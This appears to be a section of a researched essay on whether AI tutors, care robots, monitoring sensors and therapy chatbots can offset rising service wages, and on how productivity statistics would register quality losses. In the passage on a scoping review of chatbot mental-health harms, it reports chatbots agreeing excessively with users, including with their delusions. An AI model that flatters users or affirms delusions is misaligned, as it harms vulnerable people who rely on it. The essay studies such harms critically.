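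A school could save staff time by having fewer adults supervise pupils during AI lessons. Suppose pupils used AI in half of their maths lessons, as in Sierra Leone, and one adult supervised two classes at once in those lessons. The school would need a quarter less staff time for maths, which would offset about 15 years of wage growth at 2 percent a year. If each class instead had its own supervisor for the AI lessons, paid 60 percent of a teacher's wage, staff costs for maths would fall by a fifth, which would offset about 11 years of wage growth.

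Either change would bring a one-off gain and could also undo the benefit of the software. In the Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone, teachers prepared the questions, adapted the activities and led the discussions. A supervisor with two classes or less training might not manage that.

Remedial sessions like Tennessee's would be a good place to test this. Researchers could randomly assign specialists to teach groups of six without AI or 12 with it. If pupils in the larger groups learned as much as those in the smaller ones, the school would have halved the staff time per pupil. If they learned less, the most likely reason would be that the specialist had less time to notice who had stopped working.

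## Can AI care for people who need physical help?

An AI tutor still needs an adult in the room to keep pupils working. Care workers are even harder to replace, because most of their work is washing, feeding, dressing and moving people, which conversational software can't do. Nursing-home staff spend perhaps a tenth of a shift talking to residents while doing nothing else. Japanese nursing homes have adopted robots without cutting staff. The clearest saving comes from sensors that let fewer people watch over a home at night, but this saves only about 5 percent of staff time.

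### What fills a care worker's shift

In *The work pattern of personal care workers in two Australian nursing homes*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2012) timed everything care workers did over 173 hours in 2010. The figures are old, but washing or feeding someone probably still takes about as long.

| Activity | Share of shift | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct care | 31% | Washing, dressing, feeding and moving residents |
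| Talking and nothing else | About 21% | Conversations with residents, colleagues and families |
| Indirect care | 18% | Setting up equipment, making beds, restocking supplies |
| Breaks | 15% | Meals |
| Infection control | 6% | Washing hands, putting on gloves |
| Moving between tasks | 5% | Walking along corridors |
| Records | 3% | Reading and writing notes |
| Other | 1% | |

Workers talked for 59 percent of the shift, but for most of that time they were also doing something else, such as dressing a resident. They spent 21 percent of the shift only communicating. Much of that was with colleagues, and the researchers counted helping another worker with a task as communication. If residents accounted for the same share of this time as of all talk, workers spent about a tenth of the shift only talking to residents. Software that took over all of that talk would offset about five years of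 wage growth at 2 percent a year.

Record-keeping took up little of the Australian shift, but it can take longer elsewhere. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* reports that an AI speech assistant cut documentation time in 14 German care homes from about 54 minutes to 39.

Care work is also fragmented. More than two thirds of the activities that Qian and colleagues timed lasted less than a minute, and workers switched between activities about once a minute. A machine that does one of these tasks saves little time if someone has to fetch it first. Workers already spent 31 minutes of an eight-hour shift at one home, and 38 at the other, setting up equipment such as slings and shower chairs. At the second home, setting up equipment took longer than moving residents in and out of beds and chairs, which took 29 minutes.

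*Time in Care for Older People Living in Nursing Homes* reports how often staff at a Swedish home did each task and how long it took on average. Multiplying the two suggests that staff spent about 74 percent of their daytime contact with residents on washing, toilet visits, feeding and moving people, about 6 percent on social activities and cognitive care, and about 5 percent on observation.

In home care, workers also have to travel. Finnish practical nurses, who provide most of the country's home care, made ten visits a day averaging 24 minutes each, according to *What makes the work in home care stressful* (Sinervo, Väisänen and colleagues, 2022). They spent a little over half of the day with clients, a fifth on office work and 15 percent travelling. In a survey of 875 Swedish home-care workers, 57 percent dressed clients several times a day, while 31 percent gave social support that often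 (*How does the distribution of work tasks among home care personnel relate to workload and health-related quality of life?*). A chatbot might replace a visit that provides only company or a reminder to take pills, but a client who can't dress alone still needs someone to come.

Nursery workers do many of the same things for small children, but watching matters more, because a toddler who is sitting quietly can start climbing a bookcase within seconds. Suppose one adult looks after four toddlers. Software could tell the children a story or write the daily report for their parents, but the adult still couldn't safely take a fifth child, because the size of the group depends on how many children one person can feed, change and reach in time. Sensors could help while the children are asleep, though someone would still have to be nearby.

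### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has adopted care robots more widely than most countries. In 2024, 29 percent of its people were 65 or older, and the government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040, according to *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026). The government also fixes the price of publicly funded care, so nursing homes can't raise prices to fund higher wages. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 63 yen above the average minimum wage. Many regional governments have subsidised robots since 2015, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

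Few of these robots look like people. The official definition covers any device that senses something, makes a decision and takes a physical action. In 2017, 26 percent of the homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had at least one robot. About 15 percent had monitoring devices that detect when a resident falls or gets out of bed, 8 percent had machines that help staff lift people, and 3 percent had robots that talk to or comfort residents.

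Nursing homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in ways that also affect staffing. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in how many robots per nursing home each region planned to subsidise. If those plans affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, comparing regions shows how the robots affected staffing.

By this method, adopting robots raised the number of care workers by 28 percent and the number of nurses by 39 percent across 857 homes. The whole increase was in staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time. Robots also made managers less likely to report problems keeping staff, although turnover did not fall significantly.

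The staffing estimates are suspiciously large. The average home had 42 care workers, so an increase of 28 percent means about 12 more people, in homes that might have bought only a few bed sensors. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than homes without. Regions with bigger subsidy plans may have differed in ways the researchers' checks missed. The survey also counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff.

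The evidence on pay is weak. In a 2021 version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka reported that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they thought was consistent with an easier job. The abstract of the 2026 version does not mention this result.

The same three economists, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, surveyed nursing homes in 2020 and 2022 for *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024). The study used data from 265 homes, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes*. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists report that homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3 percent more care staff, or 1.2 people. As homes adopted more robots, staff quit less often, and the homes used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bed sores. But homes with more mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls.

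These associations are more believable than an extra 12 workers, but they don't prove that robots caused the changes, since a growing home might hire staff and buy sensors at the same time. Homes with more monitoring or lifting robots also had more residents, so the extra staff may not mean more staff per resident. *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), from the American technology think tank ITIF, puts the productivity gain at 2 percent, which would offset about one year of wage growth.

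James Wright's book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), reviewed in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics* (2024), is less favourable. In fieldwork at a Japanese care home, Wright found that each robot studied gave care workers more to do, because they had to handle it and look after it. One of them, a lifting machine called Hug, left less room for the jokes and gossip that staff and residents usually share during a transfer. Some care workers felt that using it was disrespectful to residents and made their own work less dignified.

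Managers see lifting machines more favourably. In 2020 Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 of them, and 88 percent agreed that non-wearable lifting robots reduce physical strain. Wright and the managers could both be right, since a machine can protect a worker's back and still take longer than lifting by hand. Employers might reasonably buy one just to protect their staff, but it would not make care cheaper unless enough workers stayed in the job to reduce hiring and training costs.

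### Companions for older people

AI is better suited to keeping people company than to lifting them, but there is little evidence that it makes older people less lonely. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, from May 2026, found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, a large effect, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the trials don't establish whether AI reduces loneliness or increases it.

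*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, published in September 2026, describes two more encouraging studies. One followed 291 older people living alone, and those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. But people who were becoming less lonely for other reasons may also have been more inclined to use it. In the other study, 50 older people with chronic pain used one of two voice-assistant routines for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell significantly in the group with the enhanced routine. Since both groups used a voice assistant, the study can't show how they would have fared without one. Both studies were also too short to show whether people would still talk to the device after a year.

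Even an excellent AI companion would save staff time only if it replaced visits or activities that staff now provide. Most home-care visits involve physical help, so they would continue. Nursing homes might save more time on group activities. *How large is China's companion robot market* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a home in Shenzhen where robots lead tai chi, recite poems and play Chinese chess with residents. But if social activities take about as little staff time there as in the Swedish home, replacing all of them would free only a few percent of contact time. Residents may just get more entertainment, which could be well worth having.

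### Watching over more people at night

Remote monitoring can save staff time even though it doesn't lift or talk to anyone. Night staff traditionally check on residents room by room, sometimes every hour, and may wake them. A sensor in the bed or floor can alert staff when someone gets up or falls, so they can skip many of these checks and each worker can watch over more people.

In *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services*, Väisänen, Karhulahti-Nordström and colleagues (2026) compared 34 care homes that used night-time monitoring with 18 that did not. After adjusting for differences such as residents' needs, they found that a typical home of 24 residents needed about half a worker fewer each night if it used monitoring. Homes without monitoring had about 1.5 night workers per 24 residents, so this is roughly a third fewer. Staff in homes with monitoring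 also spent 45 minutes more of each night shift on direct care.

The saving looks much smaller as a share of all the work in the home. At about 0.7 care workers per resident, a home with 24 residents has 17 full-time workers, who together work about 670 hours a week. Saving half a worker on each ten-hour night shift frees 35 hours a week, or 5 percent of the total. That would offset less than three years of wage growth.

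Even this estimate is uncertain. The homes chose whether to install monitoring, and those that did were more often private and had residents who needed slightly less help. The 95 percent confidence interval for the staffing difference ran from almost zero to twice the estimate. Some staff complained of late or false alarms. Small homes may also be unable to spare any staff, because someone must be there to help a resident who falls.

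The Finnish systems didn't use AI. AI might reduce false alarms and so save more time, but a person would still have to respond to the real ones.

Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare found mixed results when it measured working time at 152 facilities before and after they added monitoring devices. The time staff spent on rounds and direct care did not fall at 30 percent of the facilities, and fell by no more than 10 percent at another 28 percent. But at 17 percent it fell by more than 30 percent. Adding more devices did not reliably save more time. Among the 30 facilities that added the most, 43 percent saved no time, compared with 26 percent of the 39 that added the fewest. These figures may understate the benefit because they combine rounds with direct care. If staff used the time saved on rounds to give more care, as they seem to have done in Finland, the total would not change.

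A randomised trial should give better evidence. Goto et al. (2025), in *The Impact of Monitoring Device*, registered a trial of under-mattress sensors at about 20 facilities in Kanagawa, near Tokyo. The trial was due to end in March 2026, and its main outcomes are staff stress and walking, and residents' sleep, falls and well-being. The researchers also planned to record how staff spent their time on night shifts, the result that matters most for cost.

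### Humanoid robots in late 2026

A robot with arms and legs could in principle do the physical work that sensors and chatbots can't, but companies are still testing whether humanoid robots are useful in care. The Japanese startup Donut Robotics and the care-home operator Charm Care have been trying them in care homes since July 2026, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). The companies present the robots as assistants to care staff. According to People's Daily Online's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026), a company in Wuhan planned to lend 100 humanoids to households from the third quarter of the year, mainly for housework.

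In June, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) described home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream", though it said some developers were getting closer. Progress could be fast, but a robot that can fold laundry, where a mistake hurts no one, is still far from being able to wash a frail person safely.

Care robots will probably make financial sense in nursing homes before they do in private homes. Pesonen, Väisänen and colleagues (2024) found in *Determinants of received care time among Finnish home care clients* that residents of assisted living facilities received an average of 117 minutes of care a day. A robot that worked at a person's speed for 16 hours a day could provide that much care to about eight residents. Home-care clients received only 38 minutes a day, so a robot that lived with one of them would be idle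 for more than 23 hours a day unless it also did other work, such as housework, which could help to pay for it. A live-in robot would also save the time that care workers spend travelling.

### Is care stagnant because it is relational or because it is physical?

In Finland, Pesonen and colleagues found that physical functioning was the strongest predictor of care time in both home care and assisted living. Sinervo and colleagues found that physically independent home care clients received 29 minutes of direct care a day, while the most dependent received 102. In assisted living, the range was from 64 minutes to 131. These differences suggest that the need for company is not the main reason care takes so much time. If it were, an independent client would need about as much care as a bedridden one.

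Physical work therefore seems to be the main reason care takes so many staff hours today. But these figures measure how much care people received, not how much they wanted. A worker with ten visits to make may skip the chat and still do the washing, so the data probably understate the need for company.

The distinction matters because the physical obstacle could disappear. Even if nobody values being lifted by a person, lifting needs one until a machine can do it safely and cheaply. If robots took over all the washing, toilet visits, feeding and moving in the Swedish home, contact time would fall by 74 percent, enough to offset about 68 years of wage growth. If the robots worked at a person's speed and every two needed one supervisor, the saving would be 37 percent, enough to offset about 23 years of wage growth, and if each robot needed its own supervisor, there would be no saving.

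Until then, care will remain exposed to rising wages. Personal care seldom requires a degree, but that no longer reliably keeps its pay down. In Germany, median full-time pay in care for older people rose by 61.6 percent between 2014 and 2024, compared with 43.1 percent across health and nursing care, according to *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults* (2026). The shortage of workers has continued despite the higher pay.

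Capable robots would also separate physical care from conversation, which care workers now often provide together. The Australian care workers talked with residents for about two hours of an eight-hour shift, and probably did more than half of this while washing, feeding or moving them. If a robot did the physical work, a nursing home would have to pay someone to talk with residents for over an hour per shift, leave the talking to the robot, or let residents go without that conversation.

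## Does quality fall when people are replaced, and would the figures show it?

If robots washed and dressed nursing home residents, and nobody replaced the conversation staff used to provide, the home would need fewer staff for the same number of residents. A statistician who measured output only by counting residents would record this as higher productivity, even if the residents were lonelier. Official figures can also miss real gains. For about a third of British public services, statisticians assume that output changes at the same rate as inputs, so measured productivity never changes.

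### How statisticians measure services without prices

Statisticians can value a car by what buyers pay for it, but state schools and public hospitals mostly charge nothing. Public services make up about 20 percent of Britain's national output, and a similar share in most other western countries, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025).

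In the past, statisticians usually measured the output of health and education by their inputs (Schreyer, 2010, *Towards Measuring the Volume Output of Education and Health Services*). They added up the cost of staff, materials and buildings, removed the effect of price changes, and called the result output. Productivity is output divided by inputs, so under this method it can't change.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) still uses this method for home care in England and for treatment that the National Health Service (NHS) buys from outside providers. If the NHS replaced some of its counsellors with an AI service bought from a company, the figures would show no productivity growth within the AI service, however good it was.

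For most health care and schooling, ONS instead counts activities, such as operations or pupils attending school. It gives expensive activities more weight, so an extra heart operation adds more to output than an extra blood test.

ONS then adjusts many of these counts for quality. In schools, exam results matter most, with smaller adjustments for pupils' well-being and for the gap between poorer children and others. In hospitals, the adjustments include survival after operations, waiting times and patients' opinions. For adult social care, the adjustment uses a survey of how well people's needs are met, including dignity and social participation, so it might detect the loss of conversation in the nursing home. But ONS includes these adjustments only in separate productivity statistics. It leaves changes in quality out of the volume of education in gross domestic product (GDP).

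### One school under four methods

Suppose a school's costs total 100, with 65 going on staff, 26 on goods and services, and 9 on buildings and equipment, roughly the weights ONS uses for British education. Suppose also that teachers account for 45 of the 65. The school replaces a third of its teaching hours with software and has its existing support staff supervise the pupils. It saves 15 on teachers and spends 3 on the software, so its inputs fall from 100 to 88.

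| Method | Output afterwards (100 before) | Productivity if pupils learn as much | Productivity if quality falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output assumed equal to inputs | 88 | No change | No change |
| Pupils counted | 100 | +14% | +14% |
| Pupils counted, with software hours at half weight | 83 | −5% | −5% |
| Pupils counted and adjusted for quality | 100 or 80 | +14% | −9% |

Only the last method distinguishes a real gain from a hidden cut.

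The third method has a precedent. When schools closed in 2020, ONS counted each pupil learning at home as a fraction of a pupil in class. It first estimated that primary teachers were working 71 percent of their normal hours in April and that 40 percent of remote learning depended on parents. A primary pupil at home therefore counted as 43 percent of a pupil in class (0.71 × 0.60). ONS later lowered the fractions for that spring. This increased the estimated fall in education output from 23.1 to 36.7 percent and added half a percentage point to the estimated fall in GDP. If statisticians discounted lessons taught by software, their choice of fraction could affect measured output as much as any change in the classroom.

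### How a real gain can look like a loss

Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that measuring output by cost can turn an improvement into an apparent decline. They write measured productivity as

(*rK* + *wL*) / *f*(*K*, *L*)

The numerator is the cost of capital *K* and labour *L* at prices *r* and *w*. The denominator is the output they could produce with the available technology. If teachers start using a free AI tool to give pupils feedback, they can produce more at the same cost, so the denominator rises, the numerator stays the same, and measured productivity falls. In the school example, if pupils learn as much as before, the numerator falls to 88 while the denominator stays at 100, so measured productivity falls by 12 percent.

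This result depends on the statistician knowing how much AI has increased what teachers can produce. A statistician who saw only staff numbers and spending would record no change, as in the table's first row. The paradox is therefore better evidence that the method is uninformative than that AI will make the figures fall. Kuosmanen and Zhou also show that measured productivity in education and in health and social work fell substantially in Britain and Finland between 1995 and 2020. This kind of figure can't establish that these services got worse, but that doesn't prove they got better.

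Counting pupils doesn't solve the problem if statisticians value each pupil at the current cost of teaching one, because the number of pupils multiplied by the cost per pupil is the total cost. ONS avoids this by using costs from the earlier of the two years it compares, but cost weights can still hide a saving when software creates a new, cheaper kind of service.

Suppose a clinic treats 100 people at £500 each, then moves 50 of them, who recover just as well, to software that costs £50 per person. If statisticians treat the software and the counselling as the same service, output is unchanged, inputs fall by 45 percent and productivity rises by 82 percent. If they treat the software as a separate service with its own cost weight, output also falls by 45 percent and productivity doesn't change.

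Kuosmanen and Zhou would rather value services by what people want, using surveys or the choices people make. For example, parents could say how much they would pay to keep a teacher for the hours the school wants to give to software. This could capture benefits that exams miss, though parents may not know how much their child learns from the teacher or the software. The international rules for national accounts, revised in 2025, still value these services by cost.

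### What the quality adjustments miss

Quality adjustments miss changes in any outcome they leave out. The only adjustment the ONS lists for mental health services is based on surveys of patients' experience. A chatbot that patients enjoyed using but that did nothing for their anxiety could therefore raise measured productivity.

Exam results are a better measure of whether a service worked, but they arrive late. The ONS spreads a secondary pupil's final results equally over the five years leading up to them. If a school gave software to its 11-year-olds this year, their results would not enter the figures until the pupils were 16.

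Exam grades also depend on grading policy. The UK Statistics Authority notes that more pupils got top grades between 1997 and 2010, but that the increase was much slower after 2012, under rules that made large yearly changes unlikely. Under such rules, grades might hardly move even if AI helped every pupil learn more. ONS now relies mainly on a separate national test for secondary schools, which should reduce this problem.

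*Public sector productivity* (2017) reports that labour productivity in New Zealand's education sector, without any quality adjustment, fell by 1.5 percent a year between 1996 and 2015, or about a quarter in total. Output grew by 1 percent a year and labour by 2.5 percent. If schools used the extra staff to teach pupils better, the improvement was not counted as output, but the added labour still lowered measured productivity.

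Recent falls in measured productivity in Britain would also make a modest gain from AI hard to see. Between 2019 and 2024, productivity fell by 4.3 percent in education, 7.7 percent in health care and 7.8 percent in adult social care, according to ONS figures reproduced by APSE, a British local government association. Comparing countries may not help much in health care. *Comparability of economic growth estimates during COVID‑19*, an OECD working paper, found that differences in method affected comparisons of health care output during the pandemic, though not of education or total growth.

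### A quartet at double speed

An old objection to making services more productive is that faster service is often worse. A quartet that played Beethoven's No. 14 in 20 minutes instead of 40 could give twice as many performances, but few people would want to hear them. A home-care worker who halves the length of each visit may be giving each client half the care.

The objection doesn't always hold, because online CBT saves much of a therapist's time and seems to work about as well as face-to-face treatment. If quality is defined as the amount of staff time, such gains are impossible.

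To tell a productivity gain from a cut in quality, researchers need to compare people who get the new service with similar people who get the old one, and to measure whether the service achieves its purpose. The Turkish pupils who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but worse in a later exam taken without it, so counting correct exercises would have made a loss of learning look like a gain. Researchers also have to follow up people who drop out, since the service may have failed them.

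They should also keep comparing the service with the original one. If a clinic makes four changes in a row and each removes 5 percent of the remaining benefit, each loss may be too small for a trial to detect, but together the changes remove about 19 percent of the original benefit.

### What people get from being understood

Some losses may not appear in exam results or symptom scores. In *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh describes "connective labour", her term for the work of understanding another person so that they feel seen. She interviewed about a hundred people whose jobs involve it, including therapists, doctors, teachers and chaplains, and watched some of them at work.

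Pugh argues that being seen gives people a sense of dignity and makes the rest of the service more effective. A patient who trusts a nurse may admit to skipping their pills, and a pupil may try harder for a teacher who has noticed them. But people who feel judged or misunderstood may come away worse off.

She thinks that employers had begun to erode this work well before conversational AI, through scripts, checklists and data systems meant to make it uniform and measurable. One of her examples is a hospital chaplain who has to log visits in electronic records. The records can show that a visit took place, but not whether the patient felt less alone. A manager under pressure to save time will then tend to cut the part of the visit that isn't recorded.

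Interviews are a good way to find out how this happens, but they can't show how much being seen improves learning or health. People who have chosen these jobs may also overestimate how much being seen matters. Testing the claim would require measuring connection, and making every counsellor score every session could do some of the damage Pugh describes. A survey of a sample of clients, like the one ONS uses for social care, would take less staff time.

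### Better than the service people actually get

The usual reply is that critics compare AI with a counsellor or carer at their best. Overworked staff often don't have time to understand the people they help. Finnish home-care visits averaged 24 minutes, and much of that time went on physical help. Many other people get no service at all. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that some experts see chatbots as an "underappreciated solution to the shortage of therapists". Pugh reports hearing from people who build these systems that AI is better than nothing.

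This is a strong argument for giving AI to people who would otherwise get nothing, but a much weaker one for taking a counsellor away from someone who has one. Suppose 100 people need counselling and a clinic can treat only 40, each of whom gains 10 points on a scale of well-being. Software would give each person 6 points. If the clinic offers it to the other 60, the total gain rises from 400 points to 760 and nobody loses. If it moves everyone to software, the total rises to 600, but the 40 people who had counsellors are each 4 points worse off. Quality-adjusted figures would record the second case as a 50 percent rise in output, without showing that anyone was worse off.

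Arthur Kleinman, a contributor to the American Academy's report, objects that no evidence shows that replacing people with bots would improve care. He wants economic studies of AI that assists staff instead. But studying only assistance would not test the larger saving possible from replacing staff.

### How often chatbots cause harm

An average can also hide rare but serious harm. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 papers and lists 22 kinds of harm, including false medical information, emotional dependence, leaks of private data, and agreement with a user's delusions. One of the papers discusses what happens to dependent users if a company suddenly shuts down its chatbot.

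The list comes from 32 papers that discuss possible harms without collecting new data. Twelve mention false information and nine mention excessive agreement with the user. These counts reflect researchers' concerns rather than how often the harms occur, which Diel and colleagues conclude is unknown.

Another 29 papers were about chatbots for mental health support. In 18 of them, researchers tested how chatbots replied to invented messages or cases, such as a user describing suicidal thoughts. These tests show that chatbots sometimes reply badly in a crisis, but not how often real users get such replies or whether they act on them. The only survey among the 29 papers suggested that regular users rarely came across harmful content.

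Cause and effect are also hard to separate. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress, but many may have been distressed before they started using it. Diel and colleagues describe a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

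Because the review deliberately left out research on chatbots' benefits, it doesn't show that they do more harm than good. Much of the harm it covers involves people using general-purpose chatbots on their own, so its findings may not apply well to a clinic that chooses its patients and supervises the software. To judge whether such a clinic should replace counsellors with chatbots, researchers would need to compare how often each harms similar patients, because counsellors can do harm too.

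Ordinary trials are too small to provide that comparison. If 200 people used a chatbot and none came to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 percent, or 1,500 people in a service with 100,000 users. Chung (2026) argues that formal safety monitoring is needed to find out whether the harms reported in the media match real clinical risks. Output figures can't replace this monitoring, because if a chatbot's bad advice put someone in hospital, their treatment would count as extra health output.

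### Whether staff lose their skills

A service could also get worse slowly, as staff lose skills they no longer practise. In surveys cited by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, mental health professionals said they worried about this and about weaker relationships with patients, but the surveys did not measure whether either had happened.

Diel and colleagues found 15 papers on related effects among people who use chatbots for mental tasks, many of them students. The few experiments suggest that people perform worse on later tasks after handing work to a chatbot, though results for critical thinking are mixed. One study found that people got worse at the task but better at supervising, such as checking the AI's output. None of this research has followed users for long, and an experienced therapist may not lose skills the way a student does.

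If therapists change in the same way, the effect will depend on what the clinic still needs them to do. If software always writes the routine messages, losing the ability to write them matters only if the therapist has to take over when a patient is in danger or recognise a subtly bad draft. In the Stockholm trial of online therapy, most of the therapists who wrote to patients were still students. If AI wrote those messages, future therapists would need another way to learn to judge them.

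A clinic could check for this by having its therapists conduct some sessions without AI each year. Outside clinicians could score the sessions without knowing who had conducted them, as in Limbic's study of single CBT conversations. Without such a check, the clinic would see the saving immediately but might not notice the loss until its most experienced staff had retired.

### When staff keep only the hard cases

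Several contributors to the American Academy's report expect AI to take over routine work and leave clinicians with more complex work. If AI then treats the easier patients, simple comparisons between AI and staff will be misleading.

Suppose a clinic's therapists treat 60 people with mild problems, who need four hours each, and 40 with severe problems, who need ten. That takes 640 hours. Sixty percent of the mild patients and 40 percent of the severe ones recover. The clinic then moves the mild patients to software, which works equally well for them, and the therapists use the freed hours to treat additional patients with severe problems from the waiting list.

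| | Before | After: therapists | After: software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 100 | 64 | 60 |
| Therapist hours | 640 | 640 | 0 |
| Share who recover | 52% | 40% | 60% |

The clinic now treats 124 people instead of 100, and about 62 recover instead of 52. But each therapist treats 36 percent fewer patients, and a smaller share of their patients get better. A manager who looked only at the therapists' figures might conclude that the therapists had become worse at their jobs and that software should treat the severe patients too.

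Statisticians can avoid this mistake by counting mild and severe cases separately and weighting them by cost. The ONS does something similar for adult social care where it has the data, using clients' age and main reason for needing support. Clinics would need to record how ill patients are before deciding who gets software.

Sorting could also make the loss of skill worse, because beginners usually learn on easier cases. The clinic could keep 20 of its mild patients for trainees. Even if the trainees worked as fast as experienced therapists, treating these patients would take 80 hours, enough time to treat eight people with severe problems.

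## Will people still pay for a human?

Some clients will want a person even where software works just as well, and clinics and schools would have to keep staff for them. In experiments that offer free emotional support from a human or from AI, people choose the human a little more often. There is much less evidence on how much extra they would pay for a human counsellor, teacher or carer. The amount matters because the extra cost of a human rises with wages.

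### Why spending might shift towards people

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that AI will shift spending towards human work. Imas expects automation to make goods cheaper, leaving people with more money to spend on things they value partly because a human provides them. Workers will then move into this "relational sector", much as they once left farms for factories and offices. Americans eat no less than they did in 1900, but the share of workers who farm has fallen from about 40 percent to less than 2 percent.

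Imas's relational sector includes a service only if buyers value the fact that a human provides it. The sector therefore consists of human-intrinsic services, despite its name. Imas places nurses, therapists, teachers and childcare workers in it.

The argument depends on *income elasticity*, which measures how strongly spending on something rises with income. If the income elasticity of tutoring is 1.5, a family whose income doubles will spend about 2.8 times as much on it. Tutoring might then rise from 10 to 14 percent of the family's budget.

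Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) that income effects explain over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services. Changes in relative prices, including those from cost disease, explain only about a quarter. Spending could therefore move towards human services even if AI raised productivity at the same rate in every sector.

This is good evidence that richer people buy more services, but it doesn't show that they want humans to provide them. Until recently, anyone who wanted more tutoring had to hire a tutor, so the data don't distinguish demand for lessons from demand for a human tutor. The same problem affects the American household survey that Imas uses. In it, the richest fifth spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

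Imas's Starbucks example is more relevant, because the company did have a machine alternative. It automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas per store. But it also brought back comfortable seats and ceramic cups, so customers may have stayed for the comfort rather than the baristas.

If Imas is right, cost disease will continue in these services. Imas calls it "a feature, not a bug", because rising spending on human work keeps people employed. But it may be a problem for a health service that has to pay the rising wages.

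### From art prints to nursing

Imas's own experiments are mostly about objects. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints and varied how much they said AI had contributed. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more if it was the only copy rather than one of many. For an AI-generated print, the increase was 21 percent.

The result for AI art may be less settled than the one for human art. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas described a comparison between a single print and one of 500 copies and said the number made no difference for AI art.

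These percentages measure the value of owning something that others can't have, which is an unlikely reason to want a nurse. In another experiment, by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, could not get it. If demand for nurses worked this way, patients would value their nurses less once everybody had one.

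In *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, McGurk and Khachaturov (2026) distinguish three sources of value in human work. Buyers of handmade pottery value its origin. People who use therapists, carers and tutors may value the attention of someone who has chosen to give it. Clients of doctors and lawyers also want someone who is answerable for mistakes. Art prints are evidence only about the value of origin, and patients probably want a human nurse for other reasons. Demand for accountability depends partly on the law, so a change in liability rules could reduce it even if patients felt the same about nurses.

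McGurk and Khachaturov also report that even slight AI involvement lowered bids disproportionately in the art auction. If clients reacted to counselling in the same way, a clinic that used AI to draft a counsellor's messages might lose much of what clients would pay for the human. But those clients may not mind if the counsellor uses AI to prepare invoices.

### When machine-made goods become plentiful

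Human work could also become valuable just because it stays scarce while everything else becomes plentiful. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), which appeared a few weeks before Imas's essay. Trammell assumes that machines can do everything except be human, and supposes that a person's satisfaction is

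10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

Here *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* is that of human services. The preference for humans is mild, since machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An extra unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−*K*), and one of human services adds e^(−*L*).

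In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these amounts. Labour's share of all spending is therefore

*L*e^(−*L*) / (*L*e^(−*L*) + 10*K*e^(−*K*))

The supply of people is limited, so *L* can stay at 1 while *K* grows. Labour's share is about 12 percent when *K* is 2, 52 percent when it is 5 and 99 percent when it is 10. By that point people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly all their money on each other's labour.

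Trammell doubts this will happen, mainly because inventors keep creating new machine-made goods. Someone with ten cars may not want an eleventh, but might want a medicine nobody has invented yet. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, largely because other companies invented new drinks.

To include new goods, Trammell lets the limit on satisfaction from machine-made goods rise. With a slight change of notation, the formula becomes

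10*n*(1 − e^(−*K*/*n*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

where *n* is the range of machine-made goods and starts at 1. The table compares a fixed range with one that grows in proportion to *K*. The price columns show how many units of machine-made goods buy one unit of human service.

| *K* | Labour's share, no new goods | Price of human service, no new goods | Labour's share, with new goods | Price of human service, with new goods |
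|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 0.27 | 12% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 52% | 5.5 | 5% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 99% | 810 | 3% | 0.27 |

Human services have an extreme form of cost disease if there are no new goods. When there are new goods, workers' pay no longer keeps up with the growth of the economy, so the price of human services stops rising relative to goods. Cost disease ends for the same reason in the economy that Restrepo describes.

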